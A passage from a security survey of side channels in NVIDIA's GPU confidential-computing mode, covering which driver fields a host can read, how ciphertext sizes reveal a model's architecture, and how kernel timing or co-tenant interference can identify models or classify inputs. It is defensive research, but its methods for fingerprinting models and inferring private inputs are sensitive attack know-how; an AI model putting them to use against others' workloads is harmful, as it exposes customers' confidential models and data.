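In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues describe the firewall as hiding 99.78% of the control registers. This somewhat overstates its effect, since most fields returned only an error even with confidential mode off. A better measure is the number of fields with non-zero values, which fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the 1,042 contain. Gu and colleagues also do not report whether these values change as the GPU works, which an attacker would want to know.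 They did identify one readable value that changes, a pointer connected with memory faults.

### What the host can read on each path

The researchers found six routes between the VM and the GPU, which use different keys and formats. In the table, "signed" means that the host can read a message, but the message will fail a check if the host alters it. The table describes the drivers they tested, and its entries for the first five routes are based on their reading of the source code and their logging.

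| Route | Encrypted | Signed but readable | Plaintext and unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote calls to the GSP | Contents of calls and replies | Possibly the sequence number | Queue pointers and most header fields |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | The data | None reported | None reported beyond the headers of the calls that request them |
| Memory faults | Fault reports | A flag marking a report as valid | Pointer that moves with each new report |
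| Unified memory | Working commands and their completion semaphores | Setup commands for SEC2 | SEC2's command queue, pointer and semaphores |
| Memory scrubbing | Nothing reported | Commands that clear memory | Completion semaphores |
| CUDA | Customer data, on indirect evidence | Unknown | Unknown |

#### Remote calls to the GSP

The driver manages the GPU largely through remote procedure calls, in which the GSP runs a function and returns the result to the driver. Gu and colleagues intercepted these calls and identified them using codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit.

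The driver encrypts the contents of a call in private memory, then copies the ciphertext to a queue in shared memory, behind a plaintext header. A second queue carries the replies. Each queue has 63 slots of 4,096 bytes, and pointers in the queue's header mark the next slot to write and the next to read. Each message's header includes a sequence number and an element count, which is the number of slots the message fills.

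A host can watch the pointers to tell when the driver makes a call and whether the GSP is keeping up. If it only checks occasionally, it can use the sequence number to estimate how many messages it missed. For example, one header in the slides has the number 2,186. If the host later found 2,200, it could presumably conclude that 14 more messages had passed.

The host can roughly estimate a message's length from its element count. If the count is three, the message is longer than 8,192 bytes and no longer than 12,288, headers included. Few types of call are likely to need that much space, so the count narrows down the possibilities, perhaps to one. Gu and colleagues write that a count above one identifies the type of call "with high accuracy", although they give no figure. A count of one is much less informative, because any short call would produce it.

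The host learns little about the neural network from any of this. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA calls the operating-system driver mainly when a program starts, when it sets up its command channels and when it cleans up memory. From the calls to the GSP, the host can probably tell when the clinic's software starts and stops, but it is unlikely to learn how many photographs the software has classified.

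Gu and colleagues also warn that the host could change the pointers to make the GSP handle calls in the wrong order, repeat one or skip one, but they do not report trying it. If the GSP keeps a message counter, as NVIDIA's white paper describes, a repeated or out-of-order call should fail its check. The memory dump in the slides offers some support for this, because the field for authenticated but unencrypted data contains the same number as the sequence number. The authentication tag therefore probably covers the sequence number, so the host could not change it unnoticed.

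#### Memory transfers and faults

The driver also uses the GSP to read and write small amounts of protected GPU memory, which the firewall prevents it from accessing directly. The researchers logged 4,394 of these transfers during the life of one VM, of 8 to 4,096 bytes each. The sender encrypts the data before it enters shared memory, so the host cannot read it, although the time a transfer takes gives some indication of its size. These transfers do not include the customer's images or text, which go through the copy engines.

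A memory fault occurs when a program on the GPU tries to use an address that is invalid or not currently available. Without confidential mode, the GPU writes a report of each fault to a buffer that the CPU can also read. Confidential mode puts this buffer in protected GPU memory, so the GSP encrypts each report and copies it to a second buffer in shared memory. To study this, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately caused faults.

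The host cannot read the fault reports, but it can read the pointer to the newest one through the GPU's registers. Each time the pointer moves, the host knows another fault has occurred. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

That is reasonable for a program that copies its data to the GPU explicitly. A program that uses unified memory may rely on faults to fetch data when it is first needed, so the pointer could move often. If the program fetched different data for different inputs, the number of faults could in principle reveal information about the input. The study did not test this.

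#### Unified memory and the SEC2 queue

Unified memory lets a program use one set of addresses for main memory and GPU memory, while the driver moves data between them. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes its commands to a pushbuffer in main memory and adds the pushbuffer's address to a queue. It then advances a pointer and writes to the doorbell. The copy engine runs the commands, and the last one updates the completion semaphore.

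The driver cannot leave these structures in shared memory in confidential mode, because the host could read or change them. The driver also cannot write them directly into protected GPU memory. NVIDIA solves this in two stages.

In the first stage, the driver sends SEC2 a set of signed commands through shared memory. The signature is a code computed from the commands and a secret key. SEC2 recomputes the code with its own copy of the key and rejects the commands if the codes differ. Otherwise, it uses the commands to build 16 launch channels in protected GPU memory, each paired with another channel that tracks its progress.

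The second stage repeats for every piece of work. The driver encrypts a pushbuffer and a short set of launch instructions, then writes both to shared memory. A launch channel fetches and decrypts the instructions, which decrypt the pushbuffer and start its commands on a copy engine. The paired channel then prepares the launch channel for its next job. The GPU encrypts the completion semaphores before it writes them to shared memory.

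The SEC2 channel used in the first stage is the weak point. Its commands are signed but readable, and its queue, pointer and semaphores have no protection. The host learns little from the commands because they are standard setup steps that contain no secrets. But it can tell from the pointer and semaphores when the driver sends work to SEC2 and when SEC2 finishes.

The host could also change the queue to point to its own commands, but SEC2 should refuse to run them because the host does not have the signing key. Signatures cannot stop the host from reading or delaying the queue. Gu and colleagues conclude that the signatures limit the damage but still recommend encrypting these fields.

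Encrypting the semaphores in the second stage hides their values, but the bytes in shared memory still change when the GPU writes a new value. A host that watches those bytes could learn when a job finished without being able to read the value. This follows from the design, but Gu and colleagues did not measure how reliably a host could do it.

#### Scrubbing

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver has the GPU overwrite it so that the next user cannot recover what was there. A copy engine normally does this, but in confidential mode SEC2 does it because it can check signed commands. The driver divides a large area into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command for each one. SEC2 updates a semaphore after every chunk, and another when the whole area is clear.

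The clearing commands are in plaintext. Each one must specify where to start overwriting memory and how much to overwrite, so the host can probably read the size of each area that the customer frees. Gu and colleagues mention that the commands are exposed but do not discuss what the sizes would reveal. If a program freed exactly the memory its model had occupied, the host would have a good estimate of the model's size. But much AI software reserves a large area at the start and reuses it, in which case the host would see the size of that reservation instead.

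The semaphores are also in plaintext because SEC2 cannot encrypt. The host can read them to see when each chunk is finished. It could also alter one, which might cause the driver to treat an area as clear when it is not. The signatures do not prevent this because they cover only messages to SEC2, not its replies.

### Disclosure and later drivers

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their study, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, does not mention a reply from NVIDIA or a fix.

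Earlier NVIDIA drivers signed the scrubbing commands with a key that they also used for other work, while later versions have two keys just for scrubbing. One signs the commands, and the other is meant for encryption, but the driver does not use it yet. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the scrubbing commands. They do not connect the new keys with their report, and encrypting the commands sent to SEC2 would leave its replies as readable as before.

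The results apply to the H100 with AMD processors and the two driver versions tested. They do not show whether newer drivers or Blackwell GPUs leave the same fields in plaintext.

### The CUDA path remains unknown

The CUDA route, which carries the customer's data and launches the kernels, matters most for a neural network, but the least is known about it. In their summary of the six routes, Gu and colleagues put a question mark against CUDA for both confidentiality and integrity.

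Researchers ran a small test program that copied data to the GPU and launched kernels. They saw CUDA obtain two groups of keys, one for the copy engines and one for SEC2. CUDA then handled the copies and launches almost entirely within its own code, which the researchers could not trace.

They therefore reasoned from what CUDA would have to protect. They inferred that CUDA encrypts the data, kernel code and launch settings, and that command queues must either stay in protected GPU memory or be encrypted whenever they are outside it.

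This is speculation, as they acknowledge. It describes what a secure design needs, and their own findings show that NVIDIA's drivers do not always provide it. The same reasoning would suggest that the unified-memory driver protects SEC2's queue and semaphores, but it does not. The evidence that customer data is encrypted is stronger, because performance studies have measured the CPU doing the encryption. No comparable evidence exists for the queues and semaphores that CUDA uses to launch kernels.

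There are two possible explanations for the SEC2 keys. CUDA may use SEC2 only to set up encrypted launch channels, as the unified-memory driver does, in which case the host would have to infer kernel launches from changes in encrypted data. Or CUDA may send launches through SEC2 itself. If it also left SEC2's queue unprotected, the host could count submissions by reading a pointer and could see when each one finished from SEC2's plaintext semaphores. Gu and colleagues mention both kinds of channel as candidates but could not tell which one CUDA uses.

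Even without access to CUDA's source code, a researcher could run a program that launches a known number of kernels and check from the hypervisor whether any readable value in shared memory increases by the same amount. A match would show that the host can count launches directly, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because CUDA can submit several launches together.

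## What transfer sizes reveal about a model

A neural network's weights must reach the GPU before the network can run. In confidential mode, they cross the bounce buffer as ciphertext of the same length as the unencrypted weights. The network's design determines the size of each weight matrix, so a host that can measure those sizes may be able to tell which model a customer is running, or work out the dimensions of a model it has never seen.

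Nobody appears to have tested this in confidential mode, so the answer rests on calculation and on studies of transfer speed.

### Reading a size from the buffer

The host can measure a transfer's size directly by checking how much of the bounce buffer the VM fills. If the buffer already holds data, the host can save its contents before the transfer and compare them afterward. New ciphertext looks random, so each byte has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching the byte it replaced, and the last byte that changed almost always marks the end of the message.

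The host can also measure how much data the GPU fetches. Each PCIe read request includes the number of bytes requested, so an analyser on the link would record it. Less precisely, the hypervisor could use the page tables it maintains for shared memory. In principle, these can show which 4,096-byte pages the VM has written to, giving the transfer size to the nearest page. That is accurate enough for a 100 MB matrix but too coarse for the clinic's 40 bytes of scores. Both methods follow from the architecture, but none of the studies tested them.

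### Inferring a size from time

The indirect method is to time the transfer. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to speed up language models on confidential GPUs, timed copies from a VM to an H100, measuring from a program's call to CUDA until the call returned.

| Size of copy | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 1.43 µs | 14.93 µs |
| 128 KB | 1.17 µs | 22.8 µs |
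| 1 MB | 1.19 µs | 162.5 µs |
| 32 MB | 1.43 µs | 5,252 µs |

With confidential mode off, the copy call returns almost immediately and the data moves later, so its duration doesn't depend on the copy's size. With confidential mode on, the call takes longer for larger copies, apparently because the CPU encrypts the data before the call returns. Between 1 and 32 MB, each extra megabyte added about 164 microseconds. At that rate, a copy that took 10 milliseconds on this machine would be about 61 MB.

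The researchers took these times inside the VM. The host cannot see the program's calls, so it would have to time something else, such as the first and last changes in the bounce buffer. It would also have to calibrate its estimates for each machine. Yang, Sonji and Jog got at most 3.03 GB/s from an H100 in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, about half the speed in the PipeLLM study. They fixed their CPU's clock at 2.1 GHz, while the PipeLLM server ran at 4.1 GHz. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because the CPU does the encryption. A host should be able to calibrate easily by running test copies on its own hardware.

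Waiting is a more difficult source of error when estimating a transfer's size from its duration. Yin and Wang profiled a language model on a B300 in confidential mode and found 1,138 small copies that took 1,389 microseconds each on average. An observer who assumed that the GPU was receiving data at its sustained speed throughout would have estimated the average copy at nearly 16 MB, which is far too large. Most of the performance loss disappeared when Yin and Wang changed how the software scheduled its transfers, which suggests that the copies had been waiting for one another.

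Even without such delays, a 1% timing error would put the size estimate for a 1 GB matrix off by about 10 MB, so the host would need the direct method to get the exact number of bytes.

### The timing experiment on driver transfers

Gu and colleagues tested for a link between transfer size and time on an H100 in confidential mode, but only for the small transfers between NVIDIA's driver and the GSP, each of which needs a remote call.

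Of the 4,394 logged transfers, 453 were reads and 3,941 were writes. Transfer times barely varied from 8 to 256 bytes, because the fixed overhead of the remote call accounted for most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Both reads and writes fell into these two groups.

An observer with these timings could distinguish a full page from a small message, but not 8 bytes from 256. Gu and colleagues don't describe any sizes between 256 and 4,096 bytes, so it is unclear at what size the times start to rise.

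This falls far short of recovering user data. The times were measured inside the VM, and the host would have to estimate them from activity in the call queues. The transfers also carry none of the customer's data, so even an attacker who measured every one perfectly would learn only the sizes of some internal messages.

The host probably doesn't need the timing, because the ciphertext of each transfer sits in shared memory, where the host can measure its length. The timing would mainly help an attacker who could watch the remote calls but not read the shared buffer, and such an attacker seems unrealistic.

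### How a large copy crosses on Hopper

Yang and colleagues used H100s with Intel's TDX and broke a copy into five steps. The table adds a first step for creating the shared memory that the VM needs to copy through. The last column is inferred from the design.

| Step | What carries it out | The host's part |
|---|---|---|
| Convert private pages to shared ones | The VM's operating system, Intel's TDX module and the host | Takes part, and learns which pages |
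| Prepare the data in private memory | The program in the VM | None |
| Encrypt the data | CUDA, on the CPU | None |
| Put the ciphertext in the bounce buffer | CUDA | Can read the result |
| Fetch the ciphertext | The GPU's copy engine | Can record it on the link |
| Decrypt it into GPU memory | The GPU's copy engine | None |

The host's software actively takes part only in the conversion. The Linux function `set_memory_decrypted` changes a page's settings so that the processor no longer encrypts it. The VM must also notify the host of the change with a hypercall, a request that passes control out of the VM. Yang and colleagues profiled one kernel launch and found calls that allocated a bounce buffer, converted memory and made hypercalls. They also found that allocating GPU memory took 5.67 times as long in confidential mode and freeing it took 10.54 times as long, which they attribute to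 how TDX isolates memory management.

The host therefore gets an exact record of how much memory the VM converts, but this is the size of the buffer, which may not match the size of anything the customer sends. If the driver converts a buffer once and keeps reusing it, the host sees one conversion followed by any number of copies.

The two Hopper studies differ on how the ciphertext reaches shared memory. Yang and colleagues describe CUDA encrypting the data and then copying the ciphertext to the bounce buffer. In the PipeLLM study, Tan and colleagues report that CUDA's encryption library writes the ciphertext directly into shared memory. Their account rests on closer observation, because they intercepted CUDA's calls to the library. If it is right, the host can watch a message grow as the CPU encrypts it, which would make it easier to time when each message starts and ends.

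The route also depends on how the program allocated its memory. According to an answer in *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, CUDA's own driver encrypts ordinary copies, but the unified-memory driver handles copies that use pinned memory. The operating system keeps pinned memory in place so that a device can read it quickly. Yang and colleagues found that copies using pinned and ordinary memory were equally fast in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's profiler labelled some of the pinned copies as "managed", its term for unified memory. Unified memory moves data in pages, so for these copies the host might see a whole number of pages instead of a tensor's exact length.

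Neither study reports the size of the pieces CUDA sends on Hopper. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid measured an average piece size of about 517 KB, just under 512 KiB (524,288 bytes). Since 512 KiB is a natural buffer size, most pieces may have been full and a few partly full.

### Loading Llama 3 8B, by calculation

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a language model with about 8 billion weights. Its design is public, so we can calculate what crosses PCIe when a server loads it at two bytes per weight. DeepSniffer used copy sizes only for a network's input and output, but loading a model exposes hundreds of them.

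A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token:

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 = 1,050,673,152 bytes

The model then has 32 layers. Each has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. One feed-forward matrix takes up:

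4,096 × 14,336 × 2 = 117,440,512 bytes

The same arithmetic gives the full list:

| Part of the model | Dimensions | Bytes each | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output matrices | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 | 2 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 117,440,512 | 96 |
| Attention: query and output matrices | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 64 |
| Attention: key and value matrices | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 64 |
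| Normalisation vectors | 4,096 | 8,192 | 65 |

The list has 291 tensors and totals 16,060,522,496 bytes. To identify a known model, the host would calculate such a list for every public model and look for a match. The size of the embedding matrix alone would rule out most candidates, because vocabulary sizes and widths vary so much. A match would not identify the weights, because a version of Llama 3 8B that a hospital had trained further on its own records, for example, would normally produce the same list as the original.

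For an unknown model, the host would have to infer the dimensions from the transfer sizes. The smallest tensors are probably normalisation vectors, and their 8,192 bytes, at two bytes per value, give a width of 4,096. Dividing the largest tensor's size by two and then by 4,096 gives a vocabulary of 128,256. The same calculation for the feed-forward matrices gives their other dimension, 14,336. There are 65 normalisation vectors, which fits two per layer and one at the end, so the model has 32 layers.

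The host can check the assumption of two bytes per weight because many models have square attention matrices. At two bytes per weight, a tensor of 33,554,432 bytes holds 16,777,216 weights, which is exactly 4,096 squared. At one or four bytes per weight, the number of weights would not be a perfect square.

Transfer sizes would leave some details hidden, such as how many heads an attention layer divides its work among. A key matrix with 1,024 columns could serve eight heads of 128 columns or sixteen heads of 64. These inferences also assume that the model follows common conventions, so an unusual design could mislead the host or leave it with several possibilities.

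### What could spoil the calculation

The host needs the size of each tensor, but it sees only the pieces in which tensors are transferred. If the pieces are 524,288 bytes, the embedding matrix crosses as 2,004 pieces and a feed-forward matrix as 224. Every matrix in the table divides evenly into pieces of this size, so no shorter final piece marks where one matrix ends and the next begins. If three feed-forward matrices crossed without a visible pause, the host might mistake them for one tensor of 672 pieces.

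There may well be pauses between tensors. The smallest copies in the PipeLLM study took about 15 microseconds, nearly all of it fixed overhead, and a 524,288-byte piece would take about 82 microseconds at the rate measured there. An extra delay of roughly 15 microseconds between tensors should be noticeable if the pieces within a tensor follow one another steadily, but nobody has measured whether they do.

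Adding up the pieces may not give the exact size either. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB, but the decryption calls they recorded totaled 8.44 GiB, about 2.3% more. They do not explain the difference. An error of that size on the embedding matrix would put the estimated vocabulary size off by nearly 3,000 tokens, too much to identify a model from that matrix alone.

The host has to read each buffer before it is reused. At the PipeLLM rate, a single buffer would refill about every 82 microseconds. The host wouldn't have to read the whole buffer, since one value from each of its 128 pages would show roughly how far the new ciphertext reached. If the host missed some pieces of a transfer, it would underestimate the transfer's size.

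The software that loads the model may have more effect than the driver on what the host can learn. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's 59 GiB model, stored in 15 files, onto a B300 in confidential mode. The default loader took 287 seconds, averaging about 0.22 GB/s, or 2% of what the GPU could sustain. The link must have been idle for much of that time, and these gaps could help the host separate one tensor from the next.

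Yin and Wang's fastest loader took 8.4 seconds. It used eight workers that copied data in parallel, each with its own CUDA context, and then assembled the tensors inside the GPU. The host would see pieces from several files mixed together, but not the assembly. Yin and Wang designed the loader for speed, but it would probably also make tensor sizes much harder to recover, unless each worker had its own buffer that the host could follow separately.

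The host could still see the total transfer size with any of these loaders, but the total is a weaker clue. About 16 GB could be 8 billion weights at two bytes each or 16 billion at one byte each. The host may already know the total, because the model usually reaches the VM over a network or from a virtual disk, and the host handles that traffic too.

Serving software often merges matrices. If it joined the query, key and value matrices before copying them, the host would see one tensor of 50,331,648 bytes instead of three smaller ones. The list of sizes would be shorter but still distinctive, and an attacker who knew the software could calculate the merged sizes in advance. If the software instead copied each matrix separately into its place in a larger one on the GPU, the host would still see the original sizes.

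Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. At one byte per weight, the feed-forward matrix shrinks to 58,720,256 bytes, the same size as a matrix with half as many weights at two bytes each. Four-bit formats usually add scaling factors, each shared by a group of weights. With a two-byte factor for every 128 weights, the matrix would take up 29,360,128 bytes and its factors 917,504. If the weights and factors crossed in separate transfers, their 32-to-1 size ratio could help the host identify the format. Quantisation therefore gives the host more possibilities to check, but it doesn't hide the model's design.

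Splitting the model across GPUs has a similar effect. With eight GPUs, each might receive an eighth of every feed-forward matrix, or 14,680,064 bytes. The host assigned the GPUs to the VM, so it can multiply by eight to get the full size. Software usually gives every GPU a full copy of the normalisation vectors because they are so small, and these would still reveal the width. If the software instead gave each GPU its own set of layers, the matrices would stay whole and the host would add up the layers across GPUs.

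### Models that do not fit on the GPU

If a model stays in GPU memory once loaded, a host that doesn't observe the loading misses most of these sizes. A model too large to fit in GPU memory can expose its weights' sizes for as long as it runs. For example, OPT-66B, one of the models in the PipeLLM study, needs about 132 GB, but the H100 has only 80 GB. FlexGen, the software that ran it, keeps some layers in main memory and copies each one to the GPU when it is needed, in the same order every time.

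PipeLLM is designed to predict these copies and encrypt the data early, so it must recognise them without help from the application. Tan and colleagues found that swaps of weights or of the KV cache, the stored values for text already processed, were usually larger than 128 KB, while other transfers were usually below 8 KB. They assumed that the model was known, so they could calculate the size of each kind of swap in advance and use it to tell weights from KV cache.

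PipeLLM is the closest thing to an experimental test of size inference in confidential mode. The paper reports that this inference is highly accurate but gives no figure. PipeLLM cut the throughput loss from as much as 88.2% to less than 19.6%, which would have been difficult if it had often misclassified transfers. However, it ran inside the VM, where it could read the exact length and address of every copy. The host would have to reconstruct the lengths from pieces and would not have the private addresses.

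The repetition would let the host measure the same layer many times and average out its errors. Counting the layers would be harder because they are all the same size, so their sizes don't show where the sequence starts again. The small transfers that carry tokens in and out might mark that point. The host could then count the layers transferred between them. That count would be a minimum for the model's depth, because layers that stay on the GPU are not transferred again.

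## What kernel-launch timing reveals about models and inputs

A host that starts watching after a model has loaded may still be able to tell when the VM sends work to the GPU and when the GPU finishes it. A neural network runs as a sequence of kernels, so these times depend on its layers. They sometimes also vary with the input.

The best evidence that kernel-launch timings vary with the input comes from a 2020 experiment on AMD GPUs. Nobody appears to have repeated it from the host's side on a GPU in confidential mode.

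### How launches and completions mirror the layers

A CUDA program puts its kernels in a stream, a queue that the GPU works through in order. The CPU doesn't wait for one kernel to finish before it submits the next, so an observer can collect two series of times, one for submissions and one for completions.

Suppose the clinic's classifier has three kernels that take 40, 90 and 25 microseconds. If the CPU submits one every 10 microseconds, starting at zero, the GPU finishes them at 40, 130 and 155 microseconds. The gaps between completions are 90 and 25 microseconds, which are the durations of the second and third kernels. The submission times show only how fast the CPU submitted the kernels.

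With a slower CPU that submits one kernel every 100 microseconds, the GPU finishes at 40, 190 and 225 and sits idle in between. The gaps are now 150 and 35, which match nothing. Ignoring small delays, the rule that works in both cases is:

duration = completion time − the later of (submission time, previous completion time)

An observer with both series can recover every duration. One with completions alone can do so only while the queue stays full.

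Kernel durations can reveal information about a model's layers. A large convolution takes longer than the ReLU that follows it, and a network built from repeated blocks produces a repeating pattern of durations. DeepSniffer relied on such timing information, although it also used memory traffic that a host can't easily observe on an H100.

### Why a kernel's duration can depend on its input

Some programs do more work on some inputs than on others. A language model takes longer to process a long prompt, and a program that searches a road network may need more rounds for one map than for another. But an image classifier normally performs the same number of multiplications for all photographs of the same size.

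Even then, the time can vary slightly. The numbers in a matrix affect how much power the GPU draws, and a GPU close to its power limit may have to slow down. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on training language models, summarises earlier evidence, including an experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues on an A100. They multiplied matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, filled first with a fixed value and then with random ones. The random matrices drew 67% more power, close to the GPU's limit, and the GPU processed them about 4% more slowly.

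Gregersen and colleagues also tested an A100 and found power differences of nearly 40%, but the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. They had chosen a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling. The data's effect on timing therefore seems to depend on how close the GPU is to its limits, so a host could not count on it in every workload.

### Classifying images by timing alone

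*Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) proposes hiding GPU activity behind a fixed schedule, and first shows what an attacker could do without one. The attacker controls the server's operating system but cannot read the images, the GPU's memory or its performance counters. The victim runs ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. The attacker wants to know which class an image belongs to.

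The attacker first records when each kernel completes for images whose classes are known. They use these times to train a second model, the timing model, to predict an image's class, then apply it to the timings of an encrypted image. The attacker can train the timing model on their own images and doesn't need the victim's training data, though they would presumably need the same classifier or a way to send images to the victim's.

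The researchers tested the timing model with five-fold cross-validation. They split the recordings into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four. They do not name the type of classifier.

| Classes to choose from | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 55% | 33.3% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 42% | 25% | 1.68 |
| 30 | above 6.3%, by calculation | 3.3% | over 1.9 |

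The attack's accuracy falls quickly as classes are added, though its advantage over guessing grows slightly. With 30 classes, the attacker would be wrong more than 90% of the time. The attack is much better suited to narrow questions, such as which of two diagnoses a patient received, than to identifying an arbitrary picture.

The timing model's accuracy depended on having the times of individual kernels. When the researchers gave it only the total time for each image, its accuracy dropped almost to chance, apparently because small differences in particular layers disappear in the total.

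Hunt and colleagues suspected that the GPU handled multiplication by zero faster. They compared three versions of the network, with trained weights, random weights and all-zero weights. The all-zero version leaked almost nothing, as expected, since it turns every image into the same string of zeros after the first layer. The random version leaked more than the trained one, so even an untrained network's timing can depend on the images. The comparison fits the multiplication-by-zero explanation but doesn't prove it, because zeros also reduce power use.

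The researchers also tried batches of 32 images, which the GPU processes together. Each batch mixed images from one main class with images from three others, and the timing model had to identify the main class.

| Share of the batch from the main class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 29.3% |
| 40% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 41.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 65.4% |

A batch from a single class was easier to identify than a single image (65.4% accuracy against 42%) because the larger batch amplified the differences and averaged out unusual images. The advantage shrank as other classes were mixed in, and it was gone by the time the main class made up only 60% of the batch. In the first row, the main class supplies a quarter of the images and the other three supply a quarter each on average, so there is almost nothing to identify. The 4.3 points over guessing in that row may therefore indicate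 how noisy these results are.

All of these figures come from AMD GPUs. In preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs, the attack was "much less powerful", but Hunt and colleagues give no numbers for those tests.

### How much carries over to confidential mode

Encrypting the launch commands would not stop this attack, because it uses only timing. Yang and colleagues found that confidential mode increased the running time of kernels that did not use unified memory by an average of only 0.48% on an H100. If a kernel's duration depends on the image without confidential mode, it should therefore still do so with confidential mode on. It is less certain what the host can measure from outside.

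#### Submissions

A host might learn when the VM submits work by trapping writes to the doorbell or by watching for new ciphertext in shared memory. On Intel processors, it may also get some of this information without doing either. Yang and colleagues describe the VM's commands to the GPU as passing through hypercalls, which hand control to the host. If every launch made a hypercall, the host would have an exact list of submission times.

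The study's measurements suggest that not every kernel launch notifies the host through hypercalls. In a test that launched one small kernel 100 times and then another 100 times, the first launch of each took far longer than the rest. The traced hypercalls allocated a bounce buffer and converted memory, which seems like preparation that later launches can reuse. If so, the host would be notified mainly when the program first used each kernel, which could still reveal roughly how many different kernels a model has. The study does not report how many hypercalls the later launches made.

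#### Completions

To tell when a kernel finishes, the host would look for changes in the semaphores, even where it can't read their values. It is unknown whether CUDA writes a semaphore to shared memory after every kernel. A program usually needs to wait only for the last kernel before it uses a result, so many kernels may finish without leaving any sign outside the GPU.

The copy that returns the result is a more dependable signal. It waits for the earlier kernels in its stream, so when the result arrives in the bounce buffer, the host knows they have all finished. The host can then calculate the duration of the whole inference from the times of the input and result copies. However, Hunt and colleagues learned almost nothing about the image from that duration.

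#### The queue itself

Hunt and colleagues identified another way to time kernels, which requires no completion signal. If the GPU takes a new command from its queue only when the previous kernel ends, a full queue empties only as fast as the kernels finish. The observer can then estimate each kernel's duration from how often the encrypted contents of the queue change. A GPU could prevent this by collecting commands at a steady rate and storing them internally.

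They wrote this as a requirement for future GPUs, three years before NVIDIA offered confidential mode. It is unclear whether the H100 meets it. Gu and colleagues could not determine whether CUDA's queues are in protected GPU memory, where the host can't watch them, or encrypted in shared memory, where the host could see them change.

#### Precision

The host would also measure time less precisely than the original attacker. For convenience, Hunt and colleagues recorded completions from a function in the GPU's own software, which the host couldn't access in a confidential VM. If a kernel takes 25 microseconds and its duration varies by 4%, the difference is one microsecond, about as long as a core needs to check memory once. Longer kernels would be easier to time, but Bhalachandra and colleagues found the 4% difference between a constant matrix and a random one, and the difference between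 two photographs is probably much smaller.

Programs that use unified memory may be an exception. Yang and colleagues found that kernels took about 189 times as long on average with both unified memory and confidential mode as with neither. Unified memory alone made them take about 5.3 times as long, and the researchers attribute the rest of the slowdown to encrypting the pages that move between the VM and the GPU. Those pages cross the bounce buffer while the kernel runs, so the host could see part of the kernel's activity directly. If the kernel needed different pages for different inputs, the pattern of transfers would change with the input. Nobody appears to have tested this.

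### What coarser timing reveals to co-tenants

Identifying a model should require less precision than classifying its input. Two attacks presented at USENIX Security in 2026 support this. In both, the attacker is a co-tenant on the victim's GPU and does not observe encrypted PCIe traffic.

#### Behind Bars

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues (a different group from the Gu and colleagues who studied confidential mode), examines Multi-Instance GPU on the H100. This feature divides a GPU between customers and also splits its L2 cache, the fast memory that all its processors normally share.

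Launching a kernel triggers memory barriers, which force earlier reads and writes to finish before later ones begin. These barriers also slightly delay certain reads in every other customer's part of the GPU. The attacker repeatedly performs one such type of read and times it. The delay is only about 0.7%, but the timings are steady enough for the attacker to tell whether someone else is launching kernels.

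The researchers made 300 three-second recordings of each of 20 language models from Hugging Face, varying the prompts. They trained a neural network to identify the model from a recording and tested it with five-fold cross-validation. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.28%.

The classifier recognised the changing density of launches, so the attacker didn't need to see individual ones. GPT-Neo 1.3B, one of the models, made about 19,000 launches while producing one answer. An answer fitted within three seconds, so there were at least six launches per millisecond on average, but the classifier received only one reading per millisecond.

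Launch density also distinguishes the two phases of a language model's work. Launches are widely spaced during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once in long kernels, and close together during decode, when it generates the answer one token at a time in short kernels. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the length of the decode phase revealed the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of cases. Prompt length was harder to infer for some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which finished prefill so quickly that there was little to measure.

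The attack also worked on an H200 but failed on the older A100 and A30, where kernel launches do not trigger these barriers. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined it with Multi-Instance GPU. The signal comes from inside the GPU, so encrypting the PCIe link probably would not remove it.

#### TIMESLICE-SANDWICH

In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues used the ordinary way of sharing a GPU, in which programs take turns. They found that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on an RTX 3080. Their attacker runs a kernel that does nothing for 2.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU has to interrupt it, run the victim's program and then return to the attacker's kernel.

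The attacker calculates the length of the victim's turn on the GPU by subtracting the kernel's own duration and about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead from the elapsed time. If the elapsed time is 3.2 milliseconds, for example, the victim had the GPU for about 0.5 milliseconds. Repeating this produces a long series of turn lengths.

The researchers recorded 20 image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families during training, then trained a neural network to tell them apart. Its F1 score averaged 94.40% across an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090. They call this model recovery, but the attacker chooses from 20 candidates and could not reconstruct an unfamiliar design this way.

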